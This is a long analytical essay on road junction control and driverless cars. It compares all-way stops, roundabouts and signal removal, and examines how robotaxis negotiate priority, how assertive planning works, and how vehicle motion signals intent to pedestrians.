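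Speck considers the Philadelphia data too conclusive to ignore and wants cities to try all-way stops wherever traffic is moderate and fairly balanced. He also reports that severe crashes fell much more, by 62.5% overall and 68% for those involving pedestrians. Severe crashes are rarer, so these figures are probably less certain than the 24%. The study also seems to have covered fewer than half of the junctions Speck mentions, since Streetsblog NYC's *To Make Streets Safer, Seattle May Get Rid of Traffic Signals* (2017) gives the number studied as 200.

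His explanation for the improvement is convincing, though. Drivers with a green light expect everyone else to stop, so they cross at full speed, and some speed up to beat the red. At an all-way stop, law-abiding drivers cross at very low speed, so mistakes about who has priority still happen but do less harm.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Criteria for Removing Traffic Signals* (1980) is an earlier study that covered more cities with a weaker method. It used before-and-after records from 31 US jurisdictions. Most of the junctions became two-way stops, where only drivers on the side street have to stop. The table gives average crashes per junction per year.

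| Urban junctions | Number | All crashes, before → after | Injury crashes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to all-way stop | 26 | 1.70 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.19 |
| Converted to two-way stop | 191 | 2.46 → 2.38 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| With a poor view from the side street | 15 | 2.03 → 4.85 | 0.60 → 1.21 |

The all-way stops had 60% fewer crashes, but all 26 junctions had light traffic that was split fairly evenly between the two roads. At the two-way stops, the total hardly changed, but the types of crash did. Right-angle crashes rose by 51%, because drivers on the side street now had to judge gaps in traffic that wasn't stopping. Rear-end crashes fell by 49%, because drivers on the main road no longer had to brake for a red light. The pattern reverses when cities add signals. According to *Safety Effect of Intersection Signalization* (2023), recent American studies of new signals found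 34–77% fewer right-angle crashes and 38–58% more rear-end crashes.

When a stop sign replaces a signal, drivers can no longer rely mostly on seeing the light. They have to see the other car and guess its speed, and crashes more than double where a wall or a parked van blocks the view.

The federal averages probably overstate the benefits of removing signals. They leave out 42 failed attempts, which biases them in favour of removal if some of those attempts failed because of crashes. The engineers also found that junctions with many crashes beforehand tended to improve while those with few tended to get worse, so they recommended removing signals where there were at least two crashes a year. But regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if removal had no effect. Philadelphia's 24% is a better guide to the effect of an all-way stop than the federal 60%.

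A more recent study, Deng's (2019) *Three Essays on Urban Transportation Studies in Washington D.C*, examined 48 junctions that changed from two-way to all-way stops, so it is not evidence about signals. Deng matched each junction with two similar ones that did not change and compared them from three years before the change to three years after.

Right-angle crashes at the converted junctions fell from 82 to 17. Crashes in which a car going straight hit a pedestrian rose from 3 to 11. Both changes were still statistically significant after Deng allowed for the trend at the unconverted junctions, but the fall in total crashes, from 183 to 134, was not.

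Eleven crashes at 48 junctions over three years is a small number, but the rise has a plausible explanation. Some engineers had already suspected that pedestrians who see a stop sign assume drivers will obey it. Before the conversion, a pedestrian crossing the main road had no stop sign to rely on and presumably watched the traffic. In Philadelphia, the stop signs replaced green lights that had let cars through at speed, and crashes involving pedestrians fell. The effect of an all-way stop on pedestrian safety may depend on what pedestrians and drivers expected of each other before it was installed.

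### Roundabouts

Drivers entering a modern roundabout give way to traffic already in the circle. This is also an explicit rule, but the layout helps enforce it. The central island bends every car's path, which forces drivers to slow down, and each entering driver needs to find a gap in only one stream of traffic.

*Effects of roundabouts on road casualties in the Netherlands* (Churchill, Stipdonk and Bijleveld, 2010) covers 2,009 roundabouts built from 1999 to 2005, enough to study deaths, which are too rare to analyse at a handful of sites. Deaths fell by about 76%, and the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by about 46%. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since planners probably didn't choose the sites at random. But some roundabouts stood a little way from the old junction, so the count of earlier casualties is too low.

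These roundabouts replaced junctions of every kind. Churchill and colleagues also list studies that separately measured the effect of replacing signals. In American towns, replacing signals with roundabouts reduced crashes by 32% and casualties by 68%. At Dutch junctions, casualties fell by 60% where roundabouts replaced signals and by 80% where they replaced priority signs. These results support the suspicion from the previous section that the roundabout accounts for much of the improvement at the Laweiplein in Drachten.

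Cyclists have gained much less. In a Dutch study from 1993, casualties fell by 95% among people in cars but by only 30% among cyclists. Belgian researchers found in 2008 that injuries to cyclists rose by 27% after junctions became roundabouts, and that serious and fatal injuries rose by more than 40%.

Safety seems to depend heavily on who has priority. In another Dutch comparison, serious injuries fell by 87% at roundabouts where cyclists had to give way to cars, but by only 11% where cyclists had priority. The sites may have differed in other ways. Still, the fairer rule, which gives the weaker party priority, may be more dangerous because it puts them at risk whenever a driver doesn't notice them or doesn't know the rule.

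Roundabouts can also shorten queues. In December 2009, the London borough of Ealing replaced the signals at two junctions with mini-roundabouts and zebra crossings. *Every Second Counts* (Yass, 2011), a report for the RAC Foundation, reports that 6–12% more traffic passed through afterwards, queues shrank by two thirds, and pedestrians typically waited half as long. Crashes didn't appear to increase, but Yass says three years of data would be needed to be sure.

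### Portishead, Portbury and Bristol

In June 2009, the traffic signals at the Cabstand junction in Portishead, a town near Bristol, failed for a few hours. According to an account reprinted in ConservativeHome's *Councils should experiment with turning off traffic lights* (2016), the traffic jams disappeared during the failure, and a campaigner then lobbied the council for a trial. The trial began on 14 September 2009, when the council switched off the signals without putting another rule in their place. There were no give-way lines, so drivers had to work out for themselves who went first.

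Yass reports that traffic rose from 1,700 to 2,000 vehicles an hour while queues halved. Pedestrians took as long to cross as before, accidents did not increase, and drivers stopped using a back street to avoid the junction. Campaigners claim larger improvements, and the Institute of Economic Affairs' *A new approach to traffic in towns* reports that the queues disappeared and journey times fell by more than half.

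Even the more modest figures need some caution. The consultancy Colin Buchanan, which helped the council with the trial, had championed switching off signals. The signals at the Cabstand were also unusually unpopular. The North Somerset Times reported that local people blamed them for "traffic chaos", so the trial may have compared free negotiation with a particularly bad set of signals. As at the shared-space sites, a short trial with no increase in accidents is weak evidence of safety.

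The council left the signals off and later took them down, and the North Somerset Times found traffic still running smoothly afterwards. But the council also added road humps and zebra crossings on the approaches, and the crossings give pedestrians explicit priority. Drivers now settle priority among themselves, though some still wanted give-way lines or a mini-roundabout.

At nearby Portbury, adding signals helped prevent queues, according to the RAC, a British motoring organisation that also accepts that removing signals improved traffic flow in Portishead. Drivers coming from Bristol had struggled to turn left towards the motorway at Portbury because the A369 was so busy. They had trouble even though a left turn in Britain joins the nearest lane and so requires a gap in only one stream of traffic.

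The difference probably lies in bargaining power. Where queues form on every approach and cars move slowly, letting someone in delays a driver only slightly, and that driver may need the same favour tomorrow. Drivers in a fast, steady stream need nothing from the person waiting at the side. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signals* (2008) lists interrupting heavy traffic so that others can cross as one of the advantages of signals.

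Bristol ran similar trials in March 2010, after a local newspaper campaigned under the slogan "Put that light out". TransportXtra's *Bristol conducts traffic light switch-off trial* (2010) names the two sites as Union Street, a busy pedestrian route, and a junction near the harbour. The city's cabinet member for transport said some commentators thought people could learn to be as good-mannered in cars as they are on foot.

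Each trial lasted a week. Yass reports that all road users saved time and that there was no evidence of safety problems. However, a week is far too short to reveal any but the most obvious problems. Concerns remained about pedestrians, particularly those with poor sight, and Yass concludes that a permanent change would need measures to protect them.

### How delay depends on volume

At low traffic volumes, a fixed-time signal makes people wait even when nobody is crossing. Without a signal, drivers take turns one at a time, which is too slow when traffic is heavy. A simplified junction shows both effects.

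Suppose two one-lane, one-way streets with equal traffic cross at a signal that repeats every 60 seconds. Each change of lights wastes 4 seconds, so each street has 26 seconds of usable green and 34 seconds when nobody on it can go. A driver alone on the road at night has a 34/60 chance of arriving during those 34 seconds, and if he does, he waits 17 seconds on average. His expected delay is therefore about 10 seconds. At an all-way stop, he would lose perhaps 4 seconds by stopping and starting again.

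In heavy traffic, cars with a green light follow each other about 2 seconds apart. Each street can then send 13 cars through per cycle, or 780 an hour, for a total of 1,560 at the junction. At the all-way stop, cars from the two streets take turns. If each car needs 4 seconds to start and clear the junction, only 900 can cross in an hour.

Delay at the all-way stop rises sharply well before traffic reaches that limit. If cars arrive at random and ρ is the number arriving divided by the number that can cross, the average wait for a turn is 4ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) seconds. The wait is 2 seconds at half of capacity and 38 seconds at 95%. The table's figures for the all-way stop also include 4 seconds for the driver's own stop. Its figures for the signal include the wait for green and the delay from random bunching.

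| Vehicles per hour, both streets | Average delay, all-way stop | Average delay, signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 450 | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 800 | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 | grows for as long as the traffic lasts | 17 seconds |

At 1,000 vehicles an hour, 100 more cars arrive at the all-way stop each hour than can cross. After one hour, the last car in line waits nearly seven minutes. The figures depend on the assumed times, but any mechanism that handles cars one at a time has a limit of this kind. The signal does better because it changes sides less often and lets a group of cars through each time.

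Drivers can also form groups without a signal. Portishead's 2,000 vehicles an hour is one every 1.8 seconds, too fast for strict turn-taking. The Cabstand is a double junction, so some of these vehicles never came near each other. Others probably crossed together when their paths didn't conflict, or followed closely behind the car in front.

American engineers use traffic volumes to choose how to control a junction. Their national manual, which Deng quotes, supports an all-way stop when about 300 vehicles an hour arrive on the main road and 200 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on the side road, for eight hours of an average day. The Federal Highway Administration's *User Guide For Removal of Not Needed Traffic Signals* (1980) sets the threshold for a signal at roughly 8,300 vehicles a day on the main road and 4,600 on the side road, where each approach has one lane. A 1981 study that Deng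 reviews recommended no sign below 2,000 vehicles a day on the main road and a give-way sign between 2,000 and 5,000.

The same guide estimates how replacing an unjustified signal with stop signs affects drivers. A two-way stop saves about 10 seconds per vehicle, because most drivers are on the main road and no longer have to stop. At a junction with 10,000 vehicles a day, that is about 28 hours of driving time daily. An all-way stop hardly changes the total delay, and it increases fuel use because every car has to stop. These figures are calculated, because the cities hadn't measured delays before and after the change.

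Detroit, whose population has fallen by 61% since 1950, has many signals at quiet junctions. In *On the Benefits of Traffic Signal Removal*, Rojc (2015) reports that Joseph Hummer and Michael Schrader of Wayne State University studied a sample of 100 signals. They concluded that the city could remove 460 signals (30% of its total) from the 1,021 it might consider removing. They counted a signal as removable if stop signs would keep delays acceptable on every approach. They didn't measure crashes at converted junctions, so the estimate is based only on traffic flow. Wayne State University estimated that the removals would save $460,000 to $3.7 million a year in operating costs.

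A junction can also need a signal at five in the afternoon but not at midnight. Colin Buchanan modelled five representative London junctions in 2009 and found that signals generally saved time, though not at every hour. Siraut and Firth used this result in *The economic impact of traffic signals* (2010) to argue for trials without signals. But much of the delay at night comes from running signals on a fixed timetable, which central control doesn't require. A city can reduce that delay with detectors that change the lights when a car approaches.

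### When signals fail without warning

A power cut turns off signals without any of the preparation that engineers recommend. The usual American rule is that drivers should treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, the same rule Philadelphia adopted deliberately. The State of Oregon's *Power Failures can Affect Highway Systems* repeats that whoever stops first goes first. Driverless taxis encountered dark signals during a San Francisco blackout.

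The fallback is much harder to follow than a permanent all-way stop. Philadelphia removed signals only from junctions with little traffic, whereas a power cut can also darken the busiest ones. There may be no stop signs, and at night a driver may not notice the signal at all. The rule is common knowledge, but a driver who sees the dark signal and stops can't be sure that the other driver has noticed it too, and may pull out in the mistaken belief that the other will stop.

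In early 2023, a power failure in Austin, Texas, left 118 signals completely dark at its peak. Many drivers reported close calls and even collisions as cars sped through junctions, particularly at night, according to Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc, hazards across Austin* (2023). About half of the city's signals had backup batteries, which last six hours at most. In St. Paul, Minnesota, two vehicles collided before sunrise at a junction where the signals were out, killing a man in a transit van, as Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?* reports.

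Such accounts show that drivers miss dark signals, but not how much the risk rises. During California's planned power cuts in autumn 2019, crash rates didn't rise in the affected counties, and they were slightly lower than usual where the cuts were most extensive. However, people knew about the cuts in advance and may have driven more carefully or less often. County-wide counts also include roads that never had signals, so they could hide an increase at the junctions that went dark.

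## How self-driving cars bargain with people for priority

At a junction without signals, a person has to guess whether the other party will stop, and allow for being wrong. Driverless cars are easier to predict because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so people can learn from one encounter what to expect in the next. If they learn that the cars always stop, they have no reason to wait for one.

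### The crosswalk argument

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the contest for priority between pedestrians and cars as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but both lose heavily if neither does. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even where they have the right of way, partly because the driver might be drunk or distracted, which isn't a risk with a driverless car.

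Suppose we change one cell of the right-of-way game so that a crash gives each side a payoff of −1,000 instead of −10, because it could kill the pedestrian and ruin the company. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −1,000, −1,000 | 2, 0 |
| **Pedestrian yields** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

Let q be the probability that the car fails to stop. The pedestrian expects −1,000q + 2(1 − q) from going and −(1 − q) from yielding, so going is better only if q is below 3/1,003, or about 0.3%. Suppose all human drivers mean to stop but one in a hundred isn't looking. Going is then worth about −8 and yielding about −1, so the pedestrian yields. If the car always stops, q is zero and going is worth 2.

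The car is in a much weaker position. It does better to keep going only if the chance that the pedestrian steps out is below the same 0.3%, and few people standing at a kerb are that predictable. Pedestrians therefore gain by being unpredictable, and may only need to put a foot in the road to make the car slow down.

Millard-Ball (2016) notes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for planners, that the argument assumes the car has room to brake. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, whatever its software does. But Millard-Ball imagines that by 2050 people on slow city streets could be crossing wherever they like while traffic barely moves. He adds that driverless cars could also cut in front of each other, because each can count on the other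 to brake.

### Do people exploit driverless cars?

The cars don't always stop for pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test by Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he waited to cross, one step off the kerb, at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and might not stop if cars in the next lane don't. One man's test at one crossing can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a pedestrian would be unwise to treat q as zero.

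Many pedestrians were wary of the cars at first. On five Waymo rides in June 2023, a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) saw pedestrians and drivers keep well clear. *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* cites experiments in which people were less willing to cross in front of a car if they recognised it as autonomous. Surveys suggest that this could change. According to *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people in an Australian survey reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how people behave at the kerb, but if trust grows with familiarity, people may exploit the cars more.

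The best evidence so far that people exploit self-driving cars comes from the behaviour of human drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 25,906 nine-second recordings that Waymo cars had made of the traffic around them. Human drivers moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo 706 times and just ahead of human-driven cars 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.6 metres ahead of the others. Among cars at similar speeds, the difference was almost as large (7.5 against 9.3 metres).

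The effect is modest. If one picks a cut-in of each kind at random, the one ahead of the Waymo has the smaller gap about 57% of the time. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo (9% against 14%). In nine cases out of ten, the gap wasn't closing when the other car cut in. Alhuraish and colleagues can't tell whether drivers were deliberately taking advantage of the Waymo or had learned that it brakes reliably. The Waymo also leaves more room ahead of it, which may encourage drivers to cut in.

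Another analysis of Waymo's recordings suggests that such contests are unusual. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) covers 7,636 lane changes. It sorts drivers into two groups, one more cooperative than the other, using features such as how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the car crossed the line. Automated cars fell into the more cooperative group more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in ahead of them.

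Chung and colleagues then estimated what each driver gained from each combination of behaviours. They looked for social dilemmas, in which cooperation is better for traffic but leaves the cooperative driver open to exploitation. About 4% of lane changes posed such a dilemma for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind, and very few of these were games of chicken. Because the recordings contain errors, they present the work mainly as a method. The study also leaves out drivers who wanted to change lanes but gave up. Waymo first released these recordings in 2021, so both studies describe an older and more cautious car than the one now on the streets.

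In *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025), Elayan and Kontar used overhead cameras to study pedestrians at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Their data include 28 automated cars, all turning left. These cars began to slow earlier than human drivers did but passed pedestrians with less time to spare. In 15 cases, an automated car was in a crosswalk while somebody was still crossing.

Elayan and Kontar also found 23 cases in which a pedestrian near a turning car slowed down and then sped up again, nine of them involving automated cars. Nine is a lot given how few automated cars there were, but it is far too small a number to give a reliable rate. The automated cars' smooth speed may have given pedestrians little visible sign that the cars would yield. Hesitating in front of a car that would have stopped is the opposite of what the crosswalk argument predicts.

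Passengers notice when other drivers take advantage of self-driving cars. Those quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found the cars overly cautious and said that other vehicles often cut them off. A San Francisco reader told Axios, for *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), that Waymos freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. A car can get stuck this way even when no other driver is exploiting its caution.

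### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) used the term *freezing robot problem* for the way caution can immobilise a machine in a crowd. A standard planner predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids them all. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy. In a dense crowd, these areas overlap until no path looks safe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

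*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could know everybody's exact path and still freeze if its planner has no model of cooperation. For example, two people walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor would move apart to let it through, but a forecast that leaves out the robot shows them blocking the whole corridor.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the people together. Their model starts with a probability for each possible path of the robot and of each person. It multiplies these probabilities by a factor, 1 − αe^(−d/2h²), for every pair at every moment. Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. If α is 1, the factor is zero when the two are at the same point and close to 1 when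 they are far apart.

Combinations of paths that lead to collisions thus become very unlikely, and those in which the people and the robot each move aside a little become likely. The planner finds the most likely combination, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

They tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot in a sun hat had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was acting to avoid a collision. These are the unsafe runs in the table.

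| What the planner predicted | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's path and likely destination, separately | 126 | 63% |
| Mutual adjustment, without a choice of destinations | 89 | 28% |
| Mutual adjustment and likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

Modelling cooperation made more difference than modelling where people were heading. The planner that didn't model cooperation tended to steer the robot along the walls, where it often failed. A simpler planner that drove straight ahead and stopped for anyone in the way was always safe, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. None of the planners was reliable above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder.

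The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it. The larger problem in applying the result to traffic is that the method relies on people to move aside. Being wrong about that occasionally is acceptable for a small indoor robot but not for a car.

### Planning for the other driver's response

A car can also choose its actions for their effect on a human driver. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that does this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They first estimated a reward function for human drivers, which scores each outcome by how much the driver would like it. To do this they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goals that would explain people's behaviour.

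The planner then considers each action u_R the car could take. For each one, it computes the human's best reply, the action u_H that maximises the human's reward R_H(x, u_R, u_H) from the current situation x. Finally, it picks the u_R that gives the car the highest reward given that reply.

Suppose the car and a human driver arrive together at the original crossing, where a crash is worth −10. A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle predicts that he will keep going. Going would then be worth −10 and yielding 0, so the car yields. A planner of the new kind calculates that if the car visibly goes first, the human's best response is to yield, which makes going worth 2. Yielding is still worth 0, because the human would then go, so the car goes.

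Game theorists call this kind of bargaining a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. In the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), Sadigh describes the self-driving car's resulting actions as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer".

The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had explicitly programmed. The car merged in front of a human driver to make him slow down. It blocked two lanes to make him move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extends the planner so that the car also acts to learn about the driver, for example by inching forward to see whether he will let it through. The planner rewards any action that reduces its uncertainty about the driver's style or attention,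 and weighs this against progress towards the destination.

A car that backs up gives the other driver accurate information and leaves him free to respond, while a car that blocks his lane influences him by making his preferred option worse. In the simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an automated car goes further by braking in front of a human driver to find out how fast he wants to go and to push him into another lane.

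The basic calculation uses the human's reward only to predict what he will do, so it doesn't distinguish between informing people and pushing them around. Designers can make the car count the burdens it imposes on others, but then they have to decide how much a stranger's delay matters compared with a paying passenger's.

The calculation is also dangerous if the human doesn't respond as predicted, for example because he is looking at his phone and doesn't notice that he is supposed to yield. With a crash penalty of 10, going first is worthwhile as long as the chance that the human also goes is below 23%. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit is 0.3%.

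### Waymo's move to assertive driving

By 2025, Waymo had made its cars yield less readily. SFist (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as many human drivers do. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had been documenting the changes.

Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said in an interview for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for operating at scale in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck now crosses a double yellow line to get round it.

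Residents had also seen behaviour that is harder to defend. One Waymo at a four-way stop set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian who had just walked past the front of a Waymo was startled when it accelerated. But a regular passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown told Bindley that they now manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often the cars break rules.

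Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, objects that the change undermines the main argument for driverless cars, which is safety. Overall, though, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, though Streetsblog SF (2026) notes that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain the gap. Showing whether assertive driving made the cars more or less safe would require comparing the same streets before and after the software changed, which these averages don't do.

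### Fences, threats or slower cars

Millard-Ball outlines two ways for cities to respond if pedestrians start walking out in front of driverless cars. They could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences along the pavement and enforcing laws against jaywalking. Or they could turn busy streets over to pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edge of the district.

Fences would work by preventing encounters, but people on foot would have to walk further so that passengers could save time. The evidence of exploitation is far too weak to justify fences today. They also aren't clearly needed for safety, since crashes didn't rise on Kensington High Street after its guard rails were removed.

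Engineers could instead give pedestrians some reason to doubt that the car will stop. Soni and Fox tested this in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), using a small one-passenger vehicle. In their model, the car and the pedestrian head for the same point, and on each turn both move either one square (slow) or two (fast). Each position is a small game whose four outcomes are the possible next positions, so a computer can solve the whole encounter by working backwards from the end. Both sides become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always some chance that the car won't.

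Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take small steps to match. In 57% of the 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian eventually went first. That share is a poor guide to real streets, because the experimenters started the car closer each time the pedestrian won and further away each time the pedestrian lost. More usefully, the experiment found that pedestrians became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. The best fit implied that they would accept only three seconds of delay to avoid a "crash", presumably because nobody expected to get hurt.

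The human operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and wouldn't have been so aggressive otherwise. Their behavior fits Millard-Ball's argument well, since they pushed ahead confident that somebody would stop the car.

On a real street, a threat of collision would be hard to defend even if cars rarely had to carry it out. With the payoffs in the crosswalk table, waiting is the better choice for a pedestrian only if the car would keep going more than 0.3% of the time when someone steps out. Suppose a fleet has a million such encounters a year, and 1% of pedestrians step out anyway because they are children, are drunk, or haven't seen the car. At that rate, the cars would hit about 30 of those 10,000 people.

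Soni and Fox suggest that cars could rely on a milder penalty, such as coming uncomfortably close. But a milder penalty has to be more frequent to have the same effect. If the penalty to the pedestrian is 10 instead of 1,000, the car would have to pass uncomfortably close in 23% of encounters, which would frighten many people who had done nothing wrong.

Much of what Waymo describes as assertiveness doesn't require such a threat. A car can take its turn at a stop sign or drive round a parked truck and still stop for anyone who steps out. This kind of assertiveness is easier to justify because it addresses delays caused by needless hesitation, but it wouldn't deter a pedestrian who knows the car will stop.

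Accepting slow cars has the advantage of favouring the people who have most to lose in a crash. It could also give more streets the low speeds that helped pedestrians in the best shared-space schemes. According to UC Santa Cruz's account of Millard-Ball's work, the delays could also discourage people from using the cars.

While most cars still have human drivers, pedestrians can rely on a car to stop only if they recognise it as driverless, and the driver behind it may not be ready for the stop. In August 2026, a human driver in Denver hit the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that the driver was cited for following too closely.

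## Making intentions readable

A car that always stops for pedestrians can still hold them up if they can't tell that it is stopping. This may be why some pedestrians in the Washington recordings hesitated in front of turning automated cars. For legibility to help, the car has to give a visible sign, and the pedestrian has to infer from it what the car will do and act accordingly. A pedestrian may miss the sign, misread it, or read it correctly and come to rely on it too much.

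### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that movement can be easy to predict but hard to read. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way the hand could be heading for either cup. A reach that swings out to the right is less predictable, but it soon shows which cup the robot is reaching for.

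Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for what the observer infers. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If the robot has moved from S to Q, the probability that its goal is G is

P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

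C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from the starting point S. P(G) is how likely G seemed before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of Q with the cost of going there directly. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the comparison depends on how much closer the robot has come to each one.

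For example, a robot is crossing a hall towards the right-hand one of two doors. Both doors are 10 metres ahead, one 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right, so each is 10.20 metres away. The cost is the distance in metres, and the observer initially considers the doors equally likely. After travelling 2.83 metres straight towards the right-hand door, the robot is that much closer to it but only 2.53 metres closer to the left-hand one. The observer now gives the right-hand door a probability of e^2.83/(e^2.83 + e^2.53), or 57%.

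Now suppose the robot first heads for a point 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, then goes straight on. After the same 2.83 metres, it is 2.20 metres closer to the right-hand door but only 1.25 metres closer to the other, and the probability is 72%. The detour makes the whole trip 0.63 metres longer.

Dragan and Srinivasa score a complete path by averaging this probability over the trip, with more weight on the early moments. Roboticists still use the method. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies it with path length as the cost, as in the example.

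In an online experiment, 432 people watched a video of a dot, a robot or a human arm moving towards one of two objects and stopped it when they thought they knew which one. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would score 2.5. The effect was small, probably because people differ in what they expect. When the researchers asked five people how they thought the robot would reach for the object, each gave a different reason for the path they imagined. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object.

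The formula can also reward a robot for taking ever larger detours, which people eventually stop understanding. In a second experiment with 320 people, Dragan and Srinivasa varied how inefficient the dot's path could be. Legibility improved up to a limit of 40 on their scale and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw a path with a limit of 320 were less sure which goal the dot was heading for and more likely to think it was heading for neither.

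Crowded goals also limit how clearly movement can show intent. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. When a car could plausibly do many things, its movement alone may not reveal which it will do until late.

### What people read on the road

For a pedestrian at the kerb, the car's two possible "goals" are stopping and driving on, and early braking has the same function as the robot's detour. Suppose a car travelling at 48 km/h will stop 3 metres short of the pedestrian. If it starts braking 43 metres away instead of 33, the pedestrian can see three quarters of a second sooner that it is slowing down, and it stops three quarters of a second later.

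People do seem to rely mainly on such movements. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, observed 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely honked or flashed their headlights, and both drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire after crossing said they relied more on the vehicle than on the driver. Eye contact played a role in some earlier studies, but in others pedestrians often didn't notice the driver at all. At least one road at each site had a 50 km/h speed limit, so these observations don't show how much eye contact matters at the low speeds that shared space depends on.

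Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise fifteen more recent studies. When German motorway drivers described how they interpreted lane changes, only 13% of the cues they mentioned were explicit signals such as indicators. The rest were movements (42%) and context such as the spacing between vehicles (45%). In a British simulator, drivers moved sideways towards pedestrians when yielding and away from them when not yielding, presumably to leave room to pass. A pedestrian's intention to cross showed first in head movements and later in walking speed.

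Some of these cues are too subtle to help. When an automated car in a Dutch driving simulator slowed very briefly to signal its intention, drivers who wanted to overtake accepted the same gaps and responded no faster. Steady braking is easier to see but may be ambiguous, since a car may slow to yield or because its software cannot reliably identify what is ahead.

In American recordings, drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters. While moving, they did so least often at zebra crossings and stop signs, where a rule already settles who goes first and they have less to find out from each other.

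### Displays on the outside of cars

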